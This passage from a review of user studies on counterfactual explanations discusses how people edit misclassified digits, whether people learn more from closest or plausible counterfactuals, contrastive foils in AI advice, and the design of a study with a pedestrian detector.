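Older studies don't settle whether counterfactual images help. According to Delaney and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues tested their method, which swaps regions between pictures of birds, on 26 people. Accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactual regions, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% with no explanation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A much larger study, by Cai and colleagues, had 1,150 people make quick drawings for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier failed, seeing other drawings of the same object improved people's understanding of the system, but seeing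 similar drawings of different objects didn't. Another study recruited 20 machine-learning experts but divided them among ten conditions, with two people in each.

### What people draw when they correct a classifier

Delaney and colleagues also asked people to make the counterfactual images themselves. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits and took 50 of the 107 test digits it had misclassified. Each of 42 computer science students saw a digit with its wrong and right labels, and edited it with a digital pen and eraser to help the classifier label it correctly. The researchers told half the students to make the smallest possible changes. Five more people did the same task with 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

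Four algorithms produced counterfactual images for the same mistakes. They included the smallest-change search of Wachter and colleagues and the pertinent negatives of Dhurandhar and colleagues. The researchers compared the images by distance from the original, how typical they were of the right class, and similarity to prototypes (representative pictures of a class).

People made much bigger changes than three of the four algorithms did. Even the students told to change as little as possible did so, although they changed less than the others. The classifier had labelled one drawing of a helicopter "mushroom". People added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels in ways that are hard to see.

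The classifier's average confidence was also higher for digits that people had edited, at 0.94, than for the algorithms' versions, which averaged between 0.33 and 0.66. On most measures, the human images were more typical of the right class and closer to its prototypes. However, two of the algorithms scored better than people on one measure of how well an image fits in with its neighbours in the data.

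For these comparisons, the researchers averaged all the human drawings for each mistake into one image. Averaging can't exaggerate the distance from the original, so it doesn't undermine the finding that people make large edits. But an average of 42 attempts at a "5" may well look more typical than most individual attempts, which weakens the other two findings.

Delaney and colleagues interpret the results as showing that people prefer explanations based on prototypes, but the experiment shows what people produce, not what they prefer. Asking people to help the program encourages them to draw a clear "5", which doesn't reveal which stroke the classifier needed. Someone editing the dusk photograph in the same way might add light, draw in the shins and separate the legs all at once. The detector would probably find this pedestrian, but the engineer would still have the same list of possible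 causes. The edited picture would be a good starting point for the procedure that restores the original conditions one by one. V-CECE's evaluation found that people and classifiers rely on different concepts, which is another reason not to treat human edits as explanations of a classifier.

### Closest or plausible

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested directly which kind of counterfactual people learn more from. A hundred crowdworkers played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens a mixture of five plants and tried to make the pack grow. Only three of the plants mattered: plant 2 helped the pack grow, but only if the mixture also contained one or two units of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

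After every two feedings, the game showed the player a mixture that would have led to a better result. One group saw the better mixture closest to their own, and the other saw a "plausible" one, meaning a better mixture from the model's training data. Suppose a player feeds the aliens three units of plant 4 and none of plant 5. The closest counterfactual might reduce plant 4 to two units. The training data may not contain that mixture, so the plausible counterfactual might also change plants 1 and 3, which have no effect.

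Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from the plausible ones, the opposite of what Kuhl and colleagues had predicted. Players' opinions of the explanations didn't differ between the groups, so a survey alone wouldn't have shown the effect.

This finding may not fully apply to street images. Each input in the game is a list of five numbers, and the player can see every change. In a photograph, the closest counterfactual may be an adversarial pattern that nobody can see, as Kuhl and colleagues mention. A cut-out pedestrian also looks fake, which isn't a problem with mixtures of plants. It probably still holds for street images that people learn more when fewer named things change. This supports choosing the variant with the fewest changes among those that are realistic enough, but it is little help in deciding how realistic a variant has to be.

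### Whose foil

The most relevant experiment on choosing a foil doesn't involve images at all. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had people choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictitious characters. An AI system recommended an exercise and explained why. The researchers compared five versions of this help, with 628 participants in total. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with their version of the help, then five more alone. The last column gives the share of right answers in the final tasks, adjusted for how people did at the start:

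| Help in the middle tasks | What the explanation compared | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | Nothing, it only defended the recommendation | 39% |
| Random foil | The recommendation and a random alternative | 41% |
| Entered foil | The recommendation and the person's own earlier choice | 43% |
| Predicted foil | The recommendation and the mistake people were likely to make | 47% |

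People learned significantly more from the predicted foil than from the one-sided explanation. Its advantage over the random foil was less certain (p = 0.09), perhaps because a randomly chosen exercise was often a reasonable choice for the character. Its small lead over the entered foil could be due to chance. That comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the foil, because people in the entered-foil group had to commit to an answer before seeing the explanation. People in that group felt less competent and less free in their choices than those who saw the predicted foil.

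This gives some support to the idea that an explanation should start from what the person expected. It is weaker evidence against letting software pick the second most likely class, because the study didn't test that rule. The foils were also alternative answers to the same question. For the dusk pedestrian, the alternative answer is already fixed as a retained "person" box, and the remaining choice is which changed scene to show. Nobody in this experiment faced that kind of choice. If most engineers would blame the light, a daylight variant in which the detector still misses the pedestrian might teach them more than a variant that confirms what they already knew.

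### Confidence without understanding

In *ACTER* (2024), Gajcin and Dusparic explain crashes of a simulated car on a highway. Their program searches for a sequence of actions close to the original that avoids the crash, for example by slowing down slightly a few moments earlier. They note that earlier user studies of counterfactual advice had ambiguous results, and that in some tasks counterfactuals may have given people more false confidence than explanations that proposed no action.

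Buçinca and colleagues also found that how competent people felt didn't correlate with how much they had learned. People followed the AI's wrong recommendations more than half the time, and contrastive explanations didn't change this. Delaney and colleagues describe a study of a simulated insulin adviser in which counterfactual explanations didn't improve people's knowledge, and people followed the advice even when it was incorrect.

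An engineer who finds a variant convincing has therefore learned little about whether it is right. A better check is to write down a prediction, such as "the detector will also find the next person if I uncover their shins", and then run the detector.

### A study with missed pedestrians

None of these experiments used a pedestrian detector, and apart from OCTET's volunteers, the participants were mostly crowdworkers or students. Researchers could copy OCTET's approach of planting a flaw by training a pedestrian detector on street photographs in which people with hidden shins are left unlabeled. They could then ask engineers to predict which new pedestrians the detector will miss.

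One group would see missed pedestrians with counterfactual variants, and another would see the same number of ordinary pedestrians sorted by score, as in Sixt and colleagues' grid. A third could receive a placebo, like the control group in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), which read only that the car had learned from human experts' driving. That statement looks like an explanation but reveals nothing about a particular decision. People also need a reason to study the explanations carefully. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) asked 60 non-experts what two game-playing programs paid attention to, and found that showing them a tally of their own answers before asking for a final judgement worked best.

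Twenty people per group would be too few. OCTET reported a gain of 17.5 points over people who had seen fewer pictures. The gain over people shown an equal number of ordinary pictures may be much smaller. If it were 5 points, and participants' scores varied as much as OCTET's p-value implies, about 190 people per group would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. Much of that variation comes from asking only 12 questions, so with 60 test images for each engineer, about 90 people per group would be enough.
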